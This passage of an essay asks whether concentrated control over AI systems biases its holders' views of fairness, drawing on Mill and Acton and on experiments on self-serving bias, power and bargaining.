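# Does Concentrated Control over AI Systems Distort the Controllers' View of the Common Good?

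## The claim and how it could be tested

A self-serving bias shifts what a person sincerely judges fair or true towards what benefits them. Psychologists and economists have studied it for decades, often by asking people with money at stake what a fair division would be. According to an older idea in political thought, power makes the bias worse, because people who can decide questions for others come to mistake their own advantage for everyone's. This idea may now apply to concentrated control over artificial intelligence (AI), in which one person or a small group decides most questions about a system that affects many people.

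### Mill's claim and Acton's

John Stuart Mill gave the idea its classic form in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). In chapter 6, he wrote that once people find themselves with power, their own interest acquires "an entirely new degree of importance in their eyes". One reason he gave was that other people flatter the powerful, who start to count themselves as worth a hundred times anyone else. The other was that the ease of doing as they like weakens their habit of thinking about consequences, even consequences for themselves. Mill applied this to classes as well as kings. Much of the chapter concerns an elected majority of manual labourers, who might put all taxation on savings and think it just.

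Lord Acton's remark that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely" is better known, but it is narrower because it concerns the conduct of the powerful. It comes from the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* (1887), in which Acton and Mandell Creighton, a historian of the papacy, argued about how historians should judge the popes who ran the Inquisition. Creighton was inclined to make allowances for men in high office, while Acton wanted a presumption of guilt that grew with their power. Acton had little patience with the idea that the powerful err in good faith, and in notes on the writing of history he attributed less influence to "unconscious error" than most historians did. Creighton replied that men who conscientiously thought heresy a crime might have made an intellectual mistake rather than a moral one, but he conceded the point about Sixtus IV, the pope who approved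 the Spanish Inquisition, writing, "I think he knew better."

Mill's claim differs from Acton's on whether the powerful know they are doing wrong. Mill thought people could sincerely hold mistaken views that served their own interests. He doubted that an ordinary conscience could resist a plausible argument that made class interest look like justice and the general good. He had in mind people who were "not otherwise fools or bad men", such as those who wanted to repudiate the national debt.

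Two earlier writers had each stated part of this claim. James Madison, in *The Federalist 10* (1787), wrote that nobody may judge his own cause because interest would "certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". He treated biased judgment as certain and dishonesty as likely. His argument applies to anyone with a stake in the outcome, even someone without power, since a debtor is a poor judge of debt law whether or not he sits in the legislature. Immanuel Kant, in the *Secret Article for Perpetual Peace*, written in the 1790s, did not want philosophers to become kings because he thought power itself "inevitably corrupts the untrammeled judgment of reason".

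Together, these passages contain two hypotheses. The first is that having a stake biases judgment. The second, amplification, is that people with more power show a larger self-serving bias than people who have the same stake and equal power, and it could be false even if the first is true.

### Belief, conduct and the impartial judge

Self-interest, unlike self-serving bias, means choosing what benefits oneself while knowing that it may be unfair. Suppose a manager at a bank instructs the AI system that advises customers to recommend the bank's own savings accounts first. One manager might do this because the bank needs the deposits, despite thinking that customers would do better elsewhere. Another might have come to believe that the bank's accounts are best for most customers, but would have believed otherwise if employed by a consumer group. Both write the same instruction, so it is impossible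 to tell from the instruction alone which manager has a biased view.

Psychologists also use "self-serving bias" to mean the habit of taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. *Power increases the self-serving bias in the attribution of collective successes* reports that this habit was stronger among participants who felt powerful than among those who felt powerless. The finding is about how people explain past results, and it does not show what powerful people think they owe to others.

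Motivated reasoning is one process that can produce a self-serving bias. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) describes it as a biased search through memory. People look for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, and do not notice that they would have found different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion. For example, a student who hopes to do well may recall past successes more readily than failures. But people also want a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they cannot build one, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion.

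*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) points out that, throughout the field, calling a judgment biased requires some idea of an unbiased one. For questions of fairness, the traditional standard is Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an observer who knows the facts and has nothing to gain. The common good, in this sense, is what such an observer would choose for everyone affected. Researchers can only approximate this standard, usually by asking people who have no stake or people who have equal power.

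### What there is to decide about an AI system

A decision right is the recognised ability to settle a question that affects others. The chief examples in AI belong to developers, who train a model and set its default behaviour, and to operators, who deploy a system and control its instructions, settings or use. They include the following:

- Training goals: which behaviour earns a reward while the model learns, such as keeping a user talking or finishing a task quickly.
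- Written behaviour rules: what the model should refuse, which topics call for neutrality, and whose instructions take priority in a conflict.
- System prompts: standing instructions that an operator places ahead of each conversation, usually out of the user's sight.
- Access: who may use the model, on what terms, and which versions stay inside the company.
- Monitoring: who can read records of use, and what counts as misuse.
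- Shutdown: who can suspend the system, retrain it or withdraw it.

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, gives a reason to treat these as power over people and not merely as technical settings. Those who design or deploy a system hold the power it gives over others, as long as they effectively control it. If the system's own learning carries it beyond their control, Lazar thinks the power may belong to the system. The amount of power depends on how strongly it affects each person, how much of that person's life it affects and how many people it reaches. A slight influence on each person can add up. For example, in an evenly divided electorate, someone who could move every voter by a fraction of a per cent might decide the result.

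### When the claim predicts distortion

Mill's claim predicts that powerful people's judgment will be distorted under four conditions: they have a stake in the outcome, the question is open to interpretation, they have more right to decide than others do, and their errors are weakly corrected. It does not imply that they misjudge everything.

The stake may be money, but it could also be reputation or attachment to a project, because Kunda's definition of a motive includes any wish about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. Someone without a stake has no convenient answer to drift towards.

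Room for interpretation means enough ambiguity in the facts or principles for a convenient view to look reasonable. When both are clear, a person who takes too much will probably know it. This requirement follows from the limit Kunda described. Mill noticed it too, and thought some arguments for confiscating wealth were more dangerous because they were partly true. Rules on what an AI model may say leave plenty of room for interpretation. Lazar observes that developers present their restrictions as a way to align models with human values, which is partly true, but that these restrictions also let a company govern its users without appeal. A developer could sincerely emphasise the side that suits the company.

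Mill's claim differs from Madison's in that it depends on an unequal right to decide. If two people have equal rights and opposed interests, each may be biased, but neither can act without dealing with the other's view.

Correction is weak when nobody can make the decider listen to objections or face consequences for mistakes. Mill attributed the abuses of kings and aristocracies to their having enough power to ignore other people's opinions, and Kant urged rulers to let philosophers speak openly. Arguments for giving everyone an equal say draw on the same concern. Some experiments that Kunda reviewed also support this. Participants who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions, but only if they learned they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. Those errors came from haste, though, and a decider with something to gain may be harder to correct.

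### A test for amplification

The cleanest test assigns power by chance. Researchers pair participants, give each pair a sum to divide, and draw lots for the roles of A and B. In some pairs A and B have equal decision rights. In the others A decides. The sum and the information are the same throughout. Everyone then states, in private, what share A ought in fairness to receive. Let D be the average answer of the As minus the average answer of the Bs. Konow (2005), in *Blind Spots*, likewise measured bias as a difference between averages. Amplification means that D is larger when A decides than when rights are equal:

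D(unequal rights) − D(equal rights) > 0

The figures below are invented. They assume a sum of 100 and show three ways in which an experiment could turn out.

| Invented result | Fair share for A, say the As | Fair share for A, say the Bs | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rights | 54 | 46 | 8 |
| A decides; only the As' view moves | 62 | 46 | 16 |
| A decides; only the Bs' view moves | 54 | 38 | 16 |
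| A decides; both views move | 62 | 54 | 8 |

With equal rights, each side leans 4 points its own way and D is 8. If the As move to 62 once they can decide, D doubles, as Mill would expect. But D also doubles if the As don't move and the Bs move further away from them, which would show resentment among the powerless rather than distortion among the powerful. In the last row, the As have moved by 8 points, but D has not changed because the Bs have moved with them. D therefore needs to be read together with each side's average and, ideally, the answer of spectators who know the roles and have nothing to gain. If spectators still say 50 in the last case, power has distorted the judgment of both sides. If they say 58, much of the movement may reflect a shared opinion that whoever decides deserves more.

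*Interplay between different forms of power and meritocratic considerations shapes fairness perceptions* (Lois and Riedl, 2022) reports an experiment that used a version of this design. Pairs of participants earned 100 units together by counting zeros in tables of numbers. They then played an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division and the other can reject it. If bargaining failed, the stronger player received 60 units and the weaker 10, while in an equal-power group both received 35. Afterwards each player named the fairest division. In one version, luck alone determined who was strong. In another, a computer bargained on the players' behalf, which let Lois and Riedl check for cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with what they think is right. People can ease that discomfort by changing their beliefs, but players who hadn't bargained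 for themselves had no choices to justify.

A good fallback is a form of bargaining power, though, and only loosely a decision right. *The influence of decision power on distributive fairness* (2011) describes an experiment that is closer to Mill's claim because it involved an actual right to decide. Two participants shared a gain that only one of them had worked for, and either the worker, the idle partner or both had the right to divide it.

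Amplification is also hard to detect, because it is a difference between two differences. Suppose, again with invented figures, that answers have a standard deviation of 12 points and that there are 20 people in each of the four groups (As and Bs, with equal and unequal rights). The standard error of the change in D is √(4 × 12² ÷ 20), or about 5.4 points, so a true rise of 8 could easily be mistaken for chance. With 100 people in each group, the standard error falls to 2.4. Lois and Riedl aimed for 20 people per condition, pooled conditions for their main comparisons, and warned that their samples might be too small for the more complicated interactions. A null result from a small experiment is therefore weak evidence against amplification.

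### Rival explanations

Open self-interest is the easiest thing to mistake for a biased belief. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum and the other must accept the division. Konow reanalysed an experiment in which dictators kept 77.8 per cent of a real $5, although people generally regard an equal split as fair when nothing distinguishes the two sides. Taking that much is weak evidence of what the dictators believed. Otto and Bolle (2015), in *Exploiting one's power with a guilty conscience*, found that powerful managers in their experiment favoured themselves and admitted that this was unfair. Otto and Bolle also noted that people asked about fairness as part of a decision about money may shade their answers without changing their actual standard. Researchers can reduce this problem by paying participants to predict what uninvolved judges will say, or by having them later divide money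 between two strangers.

Another possibility is selection, in which people who already rate their own claims highly may be the ones who seek power and get it. Acton's line that "great men are almost always bad men" fits this explanation as well as it fits corruption by office. Mill made a stronger claim, that the same person would judge differently as a ruler than as a private citizen, and assigning roles at random tests that claim.

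Power also tends to bring better information. A developer who has seen unpublished test results may disagree with outsiders about a model's dangers and be right. Kunda recounts a related dispute from the 1970s, when critics argued that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could be explained by people's prior beliefs, without any influence from what they wanted to believe. Outsiders comparing a company's judgment with their own usually cannot give both sides the same facts, as an experimenter can.

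Finally, people disagree honestly about values, and some think that people in a strong position deserve a better deal. Research on more than 3,000 people in the US suggests that many accept this in practice, even if they would deny it when asked (Young, 2025, *We let those with more power keep it*). Apart from chance differences, random assignment spreads such opinions evenly across the roles, so they should not create a gap between the As and the Bs.

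Researchers cannot randomly assign control of a large AI company. When they study real developers and operators, they have to account for selection, private information and prior values in some other way, for instance by comparing the same people's views before and after they gained control.

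## How a personal stake bends judgments of what is fair

Researchers can test whether a personal stake biases judgment without giving either side more power. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their collaborators did this in the 1990s using documents from an injury case.

### The injury case

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the 27-page file of a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. The plaintiff wanted $100,000. Each student played either the plaintiff or the defendant, and each pair had half an hour to agree on a payment. Every five minutes without a deal cost both of them $5,000 in legal fees. If they didn't agree in time, the plaintiff would get whatever a judge had awarded after reading the same file. The money was imaginary, but the results counted towards the students' grades.

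Before they bargained, the students guessed the judge's award and earned a reward if they came close. The judge had awarded $30,560. In the 26 pairs who bargained without further preparation, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's, a gap more than two-thirds the size of the award. Only 65 per cent of these pairs settled. The other 23 pairs first wrote down the weaknesses of their own case, which removed most of the gap. Across all 49 pairs, the two guesses differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not.

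This gap is the D of the previous section, measured with equal rights. Private information can't explain it, because both sides had read the same file and knew that they had. Bluffing doesn't explain it well either, since a student who inflated a guess would have lost the reward. A plaintiff could also have predicted a low award while hoping for a high one. In earlier work with the same case, the researchers had warned some disputants about the bias. Those disputants expected it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune.

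### Knowing one's side while reading

Wide gaps and failed negotiations might go together for some other reason, such as stubborn people both expecting a lot and refusing to compromise. To rule this out, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Colin Camerer varied when participants learned their role in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Some participants knew from the start whether they were plaintiff or defendant. Others found out only after they had read the file and given their estimates.

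The late learners could hardly have shown a gap in their estimates, because they did not yet have a side. Once they were given one, they had the same incentives as everyone else, but they settled significantly more often and in less time, as Konow (2000) recounts in *Fair Shares*. Much of the other group's difficulty in settling therefore seems to have come from reading the file with a side already in mind. An earlier experiment in the series, also described by Konow, suggests what happens during the reading. After negotiating, participants recalled more arguments for their own side than for the other and gave those arguments more weight. This tendency was weaker in pairs who had settled. The pattern fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning.

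Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the timing experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who learned their roles early again settled less often, and in their analysis the self-serving weighing of legal arguments accounted for the whole effect. But the effect was substantially smaller than in 1995, and a Bayesian analysis, which compares how credible rival hypotheses are given the new data, favoured a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication a success because the results went in the same direction, which is a generous reading. The experiments provide better evidence of a gap between the two sides' expectations than of any particular estimate of how much learning roles early harms bargaining.

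*Egocentric Norm Adoption* (Neuber, 2021) cites an experiment in which financial advisers deceived themselves more about which option was best if they learned of their own incentive before evaluating the options. The bank manager in the previous section is in much the same position, because the manager knows which accounts the bank needs to sell before comparing them with a competitor's.

### Two defensible answers

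A guess about a judge's award can be checked against the actual award, but many questions of fairness have no such answer, which leaves more room for interpretation. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which Messick and Sentis asked people to imagine that they and someone else had done the same job, one for seven hours and the other for ten. The seven-hour worker had been paid $25. On average, participants who imagined working the ten hours thought they should get $35.24, while those who imagined the other person working the ten hours thought $30.29 was fair.

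Equal pay would have meant $25 for the longer day, and pay in proportion to hours would have meant $35.71. The people who stood to gain gave figures very close to proportional pay, while the others gave figures about halfway between the two. Both groups could base their answers on respectable principles.

Professional negotiators can do something similar when they choose comparisons. *Conveniently Upset* (Di Tella and Pérez-Truglia, 2010) cites a study of teachers' pay talks in the US, where negotiators made biased choices about which school districts were comparable. The bias was correlated with strikes. But people don't exploit every loose definition. The paper also cites a survey of Mormons, who pay a tithe on their income, which found little evidence that respondents defined "income" to suit themselves.

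### Konow's model of self-deception

Konow's model allows for self-serving bias and open self-interest in the same person. The dictator in a dictator game chooses how much to take and also how much to believe it is fair to take. The dictator picks the two amounts that make u, overall satisfaction, as large as possible:

u = v(y) − f(y − φ, α) − c(φ − η, β)

- y is the amount the dictator takes, and v(y) is the satisfaction of having it. Each extra dollar adds something, but less than the one before.
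- φ is the amount the dictator believes it is fair to take.
- η is the entitlement, the amount the same person would call fair as a detached observer with no stake.
- f is the discomfort of taking an amount that differs from φ. This is cognitive dissonance, and it rises ever more steeply as y moves away from φ.
- c is the cost of self-deception, which includes the effort of finding arguments and the unpleasantness of rationalising. It rises in the same way as φ moves away from η.
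- α and β, each between 0 and 1, set the strength of the two costs. At 0 the cost vanishes, and at 1 it is prohibitive.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are $10 to divide and that η is $5. Let v(y) = 3y − y²/8, let the discomfort be ½(y − φ)² and let the cost of self-deception be ¼(φ − 5)². At the best choice, taking one more cent adds exactly as much satisfaction as discomfort:

3 − y/4 = y − φ

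Believing that one more cent is fair also saves exactly as much discomfort as it costs in self-deception:

y − φ = ½(φ − 5)

The second equation gives y = 1.5φ − 2.5. Substituting this into the first gives 0.875φ = 6.125, so φ = 7 and y = 8. The dictator takes $8 and believes $7 would be fair. Of the $3 above the entitlement, $2 comes from self-deception and $1 from knowing greed.

Changing the two costs produces different kinds of dictator:

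| Invented dictator | Believes fair (φ) | Takes (y) |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $7.00 | $8.00 |
| Feels twice the discomfort at taking more than seems fair | $7.15 | $7.69 |
| Cannot bear to take more than seems fair (α = 1) | $7.33 | $7.33 |
| Cannot deceive themselves (β = 1) | $5.00 | $6.40 |
| Can do neither (α = β = 1) | $5.00 | $5.00 |

A stronger conscience makes the dictator take less but distorts their belief about what is fair even more. Konow proved that this holds in general, except where someone has already reached a limit, such as taking everything. With these figures, a person who would never knowingly take more than a fair share takes $7.33, while someone who is willing to be a little unfair but can't deceive themselves about it takes only $6.40. Mill worried about people of ordinary conscience for much the same reason.

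### Separating belief from greed

Konow tested the model on students at Loyola Marymount University, who earned money in pairs by preparing letters for mailing. He assumed that people hold an accountability principle, under which a fair share depends on what someone can influence. For the letters this gives

η = (own letters ÷ both people's letters) × total money

In the most relevant version, both members of a pair prepared ten letters, but Konow credited the dictator with 55 to 75 cents a letter and the partner with 45 to 25 cents. The instructions called the difference "completely arbitrary", so under the accountability principle each deserved half the money.

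Konow paid some participants a fixed fee to divide the money between two other people in this situation. These outsiders gave the person with the higher credit 50.8 per cent on average, close to an equal split, while dictators dividing between themselves and a partner took 59.2 per cent. In another version, everyone received the same credit per letter but some people prepared more letters than others. Outsiders divided the money roughly in proportion to the work, while dictators who had prepared 51.6 per cent of the letters on average took 64.4 per cent of the money.

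The dictators with the arbitrary credits then faced an unexpected second round, in which each divided money between two strangers, one with the dictator's own high credit and one with the partner's low credit. They had nothing to gain this time, so those who had only been greedy should have split the money equally, while those who had come to believe that a higher credit deserved more should have favoured the stranger with the high credit.

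On average, that stranger received 55.8 per cent. Many dictators had been fair throughout, which lowers this average. Those who had treated their partner unfairly took an average of 73.2 per cent for themselves and then gave the stranger 59.1 per cent. By those averages, about 9 of the 23 percentage points above an equal split, or roughly 40 per cent, remained once the dictators had no stake. Konow estimated that 57 per cent was due to self-deception. He calculated the proportion separately for each unfair dictator, left out those whose choices did not fit the model, and averaged the results.

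The dictators also explained their choices in writing. One whom Konow classed as self-deceptive wrote, "For some reason I believed that I was getting more money for a reason." Another, classed as selfish, wrote, "I took advantage of the position I was put in", and then split the strangers' money equally.

The second round measures belief imperfectly. It came only minutes after the first, and the experimenter knew who had made each decision, so some dictators may have repeated a division to look consistent. Another problem probably made self-deception look smaller than it was. Almost a quarter of the unfair dictators said they doubted that their partner existed, which would have made taking the money feel harmless. Without them, Konow's estimate rises to 71 per cent.

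The size of the excuse seems to have mattered too. For each extra dollar that the arbitrary credit gave the dictator, the stranger in the same position received about 43 cents more in the second round. But the amount dictators took for themselves in the first round showed no clear relation to the credit, so Konow called this part of the evidence partly inconclusive. Because every dictator had the sole right to decide, his experiment does not show whether people with an equal say would have deceived themselves less.

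### Thinking worse of the other person

People who want to take more can also ease their conscience by lowering their opinion of whoever loses. Di Tella and Pérez-Truglia tested this with 64 students in Argentina. Each pair started with 20 tokens, ten per person. One player, the allocator, decided how to split them. At the same time, the other, the seller, chose whether the tokens were worth $2 each, or $1 each with an extra $10 for the seller alone. An allocator who thought the seller had chosen the extra $10 had an excuse for taking more.

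A random draw let some allocators take up to eight of the seller's tokens and others only two. The sellers didn't know the limits, so the limits couldn't have affected their choices. Allocators with the higher limit took six tokens on average, and the others took 1.5. Those with the higher limit were also 40 percentage points more likely to say that their own seller had accepted the side payment, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019). Their guesses of the share of all sellers who had accepted it were about 20 percentage points higher, even though a correct answer earned $5. With only about 30 allocators in total, this second difference was less certain (p = 0.078). *Conveniently Upset* (Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2015), the journal version, again reported that people who could take more thought worse of the other player, even when accuracy earned a prize.

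*On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* (Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber, 2019) was the first to compare the allocators' guesses about the sellers with the truth. Allocators who could take a lot were nearly right, while those who could take little had thought too well of the sellers.

Ging-Jehli and colleagues then ran the game again in Zurich with 106 allocators. They added 55 observers, who read the instructions and made the same guesses but had no part in the game.

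| Share of sellers taking the side payment | Actual | Guess by allocators who could take 8 | Guess by allocators who could take 2 | Guess by observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Tella and colleagues, first experiment | 75% | 69% | 49% | none asked |
| Di Tella and colleagues, second experiment | 66% | 64% | 48% | none asked |
| Ging-Jehli and colleagues | 42% | 47% | 33% | 46% |

The retest confirms that people who could take more had a lower opinion of the other player than people who could take less, but not that this opinion was lower than the facts warranted. In Zurich, the guesses of people who could take more were statistically indistinguishable from the observers'.

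Ging-Jehli and colleagues had already found something similar in a different game with 240 participants. The first mover could take money from the second mover, which also limited how much the second mover could take back. First movers could therefore have justified taking money by expecting the worst of the other player. But their guesses about what second movers would do were close to both the observers' guesses and what second movers actually did. In the one case with a clear difference, first movers were slightly too trusting.

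To explain both results, Ging-Jehli and colleagues suggested that people like to believe that those they share with deserve it. An allocator who can take only two tokens will leave the seller with most of theirs anyway, and so can enjoy thinking well of the seller. An allocator who can take eight would have to give up more tokens to act on that good opinion. They also raised a simpler possibility. The allocators knew how much they could take but the sellers didn't, and people find it hard to ignore what they know when they guess how someone less informed will act.

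The people with more opportunity to take had more accurate beliefs, which fits poorly with the claim about power. A researcher who compared only the two groups of allocators might have concluded that opportunity had distorted judgment. The experiment is also not a clean test of amplification, because a higher limit gives the allocator both more power and more to gain.

### Bias with nothing to gain

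In Konow's model, people change their beliefs to excuse what they take. Neuber's experiment at the University of Bonn removed the need for an excuse. He put 372 participants, most of them university students, into pairs and arranged the pairs in a circle. Each person divided points between the two members of the next pair, so nobody could affect their own payment. But everyone knew which principle they would want others to apply to them.

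Each participant made two decisions, each on a scale of 20 options. The first set equality against efficiency. Option 1 gave both people 200 points, while option 20 gave one person 990 and the other 10. Higher options increased the total but divided it less equally. The second decision set equality against reward for performance. One person could win the pair 1,000 points by estimating the number of dots in a picture, and the options ranged from an equal split to 975 points for the winner and 25 for the other.

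Participants who would have gained from efficiency chose option 9.8 on average, which is close to giving the two recipients 775 and 110 points. Those who would have gained from equality chose 7.2, which is close to giving them 640 and 140. In the other decision, participants whose role benefited from rewarding performance chose 7.3 on average and the others chose 4.1, roughly the difference between giving the winner 650 points and 575. These shifts of 0.37 and 0.47 standard deviations are moderate, but a random role in a short experiment gives people a much smaller stake than a salary or a career does.

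Loyalty to people in the same position could have produced this pattern, so Neuber designed the roles to rule it out. Each participant shared one role with one recipient and the other role with the other recipient. A participant who followed their own interest would therefore favour one recipient in the first decision and the other in the second. On average, participants did this. Those who stood to gain from equality in one decision also tended to choose more equal divisions in the other, which suggests that they carried a principle between decisions, although the evidence for this was weaker.

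Afterwards, Neuber paid participants for accurate guesses about what other people had chosen. These guesses, which reflect what participants took the prevailing standard to be, leaned towards each person's own interest by 0.32 and 0.42 standard deviations, almost as much as their decisions had. This need not be a separate distortion, because people generally overestimate how many others agree with them. But the result makes deliberate favouritism a less likely explanation, since someone who knew they were bending a rule would have had good reason to predict that others would not bend it the same way.

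Neuber thinks that people judge a rule partly by how it would feel from their own position and can't fully set that feeling aside. Participants who were good at seeing other people's point of view were less biased, which fits this explanation, though that ability was self-reported. If he is right, removing a person's stake in a particular decision won't fully remove the bias when they still benefit from the principle behind it. For example, an employee who writes behaviour rules for an AI model may gain nothing from any single rule and still lean towards principles that suit the company. This is an inference from students who were dividing points and had no employer's interests to consider.

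Surveys about redistribution show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Neuber cites evidence that people with higher incomes are less supportive of redistribution within their own country but, in donor countries, more supportive of foreign aid. Generosity towards the poor would not explain both results. Neuber's explanation is that poorer people in rich countries would gain from redistribution at home and suspect that foreign aid uses money they might otherwise receive. He also points to US data in which people from richer families were less supportive of redistribution even after allowing for their current income, as if they had kept a view that once suited them. However, these people's incomes were not randomly assigned, and growing up rich or poor also changes what a person knows about poverty, so self-interest may not be the only cause of these differences.

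## What happens when one side gets the right to decide

None of the experiments in the previous section varied the right to decide while keeping the stake the same. To test amplification, researchers have to do that and then ask every participant what would be fair. Many experiments on power record only what participants do.

### A worker and an idle partner

The experiment in *The influence of decision power on distributive fairness* gave the right to divide a gain to the worker, the idle partner or both. Participants with the full right to decide had significantly more self-serving views of fairness. In an earlier version of the paper, *The role of power for distributive fairness*, Rode and Le Menestrel (2007) also reported that power strengthened the bias, "in particular absolute power".

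The design separates the effect of power from that of merit. If only workers ever decided, a high claim might reflect their effort rather than their power, but in another group the idle partners had the same right to decide. Sharing the right provided the equal-power comparison needed to test for amplification. According to Lois and Riedl, compared with sharing the right, having it alone changed people's views of fairness more than having no say did.

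But sharing a decision also forces people to deal with each other's objections, so the comparison changes both the right to decide and the strength of correction, two of the conditions in Mill's claim. The two usually change together in politics and business, but we can't tell from the experiment whether people become biased because they have the right to decide or because nobody can stop them.

### Proposing a division and having a good fallback

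Lois and Riedl separated two forms of bargaining power: the proposer's role in an ultimatum game and a good fallback, worth 60 units against the partner's 10. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited UK residents online. Responders set the lowest amount they would accept without seeing the offer. Either the proposer or the responder could have the good fallback, so its effect did not depend on who made the offer.

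The first experiment had 247 participants. Some received their fallbacks by luck and others according to how well they had done in an earlier task. The second had 372 participants. Some learned that they had contributed more to the work than their partner, some that they had contributed less, and the rest only that one of the two had contributed more, not which one.

The table shows how strongly each form of power affected bargaining and views of fairness, measured by partial eta squared. This is the share of the variation in answers associated with one factor, after excluding the variation associated with the others. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

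| Effect | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback on bargaining | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.40) | 0.19 (0.12 to 0.26) |
| Proposer's role on bargaining | 0.23 (0.14 to 0.32) | 0.13 (0.07 to 0.19) |
| Fallback on views of fairness | 0.21 (0.12 to 0.29) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |
| Proposer's role on views of fairness | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.09) | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.06) |

Both forms of power went with more self-serving views, but the fallback had three to seven times the effect of the role. This fits poorly with Mill's claim, because the role is closer to a decision right. But proposing is only a weak decision right when the partner can refuse. There was no group in which both people could propose, so the small effect of the role might come from proposers raising their claims or from responders lowering theirs.

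The larger effect is harder to interpret as bias. Someone with a fallback of 60 can argue that the two fallbacks already account for 70 units and that a deal creates only the other 30. Splitting those 30 equally would give them 75 and the other side 25. Many people would reject this argument, but an impartial spectator might accept part of it. Lois and Riedl did not ask any spectators, so some of the movement may reflect a principle that people without a stake would also apply.

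The second experiment also found no evidence that powerful people take more advantage of room for interpretation. Good news about their contribution raised people's claims and bad news lowered them, but by similar amounts for the strong and the weak. Lois and Riedl had expected people in strong positions to make the most of flattering news. Powerful people also did not exploit the ambiguous message more than others did. Lois and Riedl suggest the news was too coarse to support much of an excuse, because nobody learned how large the difference in contributions was.

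### Why the weak mostly kept their standard

In the second experiment, people with a good fallback thought it fair to keep 3.4 units more than people with equal fallbacks did (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 5.3). People with a poor fallback did not differ clearly from the equal-power group. This asymmetry matters because of how D, the gap between the two sides' answers, works. If F is the share that people think it fair to keep for themselves, then

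change in D = (F with a good fallback − F with equal fallbacks) + (F with a poor fallback − F with equal fallbacks)

Suppose people with equal fallbacks think 51 units is fair for themselves. The two claims add up to 102, so D is 2. If a good fallback raises one claim to 54.4 and a poor one leaves the other at 51, D rises to 5.4, which is amplification. If the side with the poor fallback had instead lowered its claim by 3.4 units, D would have stayed at 2. The actual rise in D is uncertain because people with poor fallbacks may have changed their claims even though no clear shift was found.

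Responders with a poor fallback were willing to accept 12.7 units less than responders with equal fallbacks in the first experiment, and 8 units less in the second, but they did not come to think the worse deal was fair.

Lois and Riedl offer two explanations. The first is that people generally prefer beliefs that flatter them, so "I deserve more" is easier to adopt than "I deserve less". The second is that people with little choice have little to justify. Konow's model supports a similar expectation because it describes someone who chooses how much to take, while a responder with a poor fallback mostly has to accept what they are offered.

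The first experiment only partly fits the general claim that the powerful change their views and the powerless don't. Proposers with a good fallback called a larger share fair, whether luck or effort had set the fallback, while a poor one made no difference. Responders' views changed only when the fallbacks reflected effort. Those who had earned 60 then claimed more, and those who had earned only 10 claimed less, which looks more like a shared belief in merit than like bias on one side. When luck set the fallbacks, even responders with 60 did not clearly change their views. The second experiment found no such difference between proposers and responders.

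In all three experiments, most participants, powerful or not, chose an equal or nearly equal split. Power shifted the averages by a few units in a hundred and did not replace the ordinary standard of fairness. Lois and Riedl think the effects would be larger outside the laboratory, where hierarchies last longer and people often think they have earned their position. That is plausible, but experiments with strangers who meet once online cannot confirm it.

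### When a computer does the bargaining

In the first two experiments, people who bargained harder also tended to call a larger share fair. Lois and Riedl suspected that people first use their power and then adjust their view of fairness to ease cognitive dissonance. They estimated this route with a mediation analysis, which multiplies two quantities:

indirect effect = a × b

Here a is how much more people demand when they have power, and b is how much the share they call fair rises with each extra unit they demand, comparing people with equal power. In the first experiment, the indirect effect on views of fairness was 2.6 units for having a good fallback and 4.5 for being the proposer. The proposer figure calls for some caution, because a proposer's demand is what they hope to get, while a responder's minimum is the least they will accept.

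A correlation between demands and beliefs can't show which came first. People may bargain hard because they already think they deserve more. The third experiment addressed this by taking the bargaining out of participants' hands:

1. A new group of 123 people received their roles and fallbacks by luck, as in one version of the first experiment.
2. A computer then made each proposer's offer or set each responder's minimum.
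3. Lois and Riedl matched the computer's choices to those of people who had held the same role and fallback in the first experiment, so both groups faced similar bargaining.
4. Participants then said which division was fairest.

Lois and Riedl compared the answers with those of the earlier participants who had bargained for themselves with fallbacks assigned by luck. For those earlier participants, the indirect effects were 2.7 units for a good fallback, −2.9 for a poor one and 4.0 for the proposer's role. In the computer group, none of these effects was distinguishable from zero. The reported differences between the groups imply values of about 0.3, −0.3 and 0.5 for the computer group.

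This is good evidence against anchoring, in which people simply adopt whatever number they have just seen, because both groups saw similar numbers. Lois and Riedl also conclude that it rules out the reverse order, in which beliefs shape behaviour, but the evidence for this is weaker. Even if people's beliefs had determined their demands, the link between the two would vanish once a computer chose the demands, because it had no information about anyone's beliefs. A more direct test would be whether power changed beliefs less when the computer played. The groups also came from separate rounds of recruitment, so participants were not randomly assigned between them.

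The result fits the idea that people adjust their principles to excuse their own choices. It is weaker evidence about delegation to AI, because these participants gave the computer no instructions and so had little reason to feel responsible for what it did.

### Principles stated before and after play

Asking people what they consider fair both before and after they use power seems a natural way to test whether their views change afterwards. Rustichini and Villeval (2014), in *Moral Hypocrisy, Power and Social Preferences*, did this with 83 students in Lyon. In the first session, the students gave the range of divisions they considered fair in the dictator game, the ultimatum game and a trust game, in which one player sends money that is tripled and the other decides how much to return. They did this first from one player's position and then from the other's. At least a week later, they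 played all three games for money, with roles assigned at random for each game, and then gave their ranges again.

Even before playing, the students thought the dictator could fairly keep more than half of the money. From the dictator's position, they considered it fair on average to give the other person between 24 and 58 per cent, a range with a midpoint of about 41 per cent. When they imagined being the person who had to accept the division, the minimum they considered fair was not significantly different.

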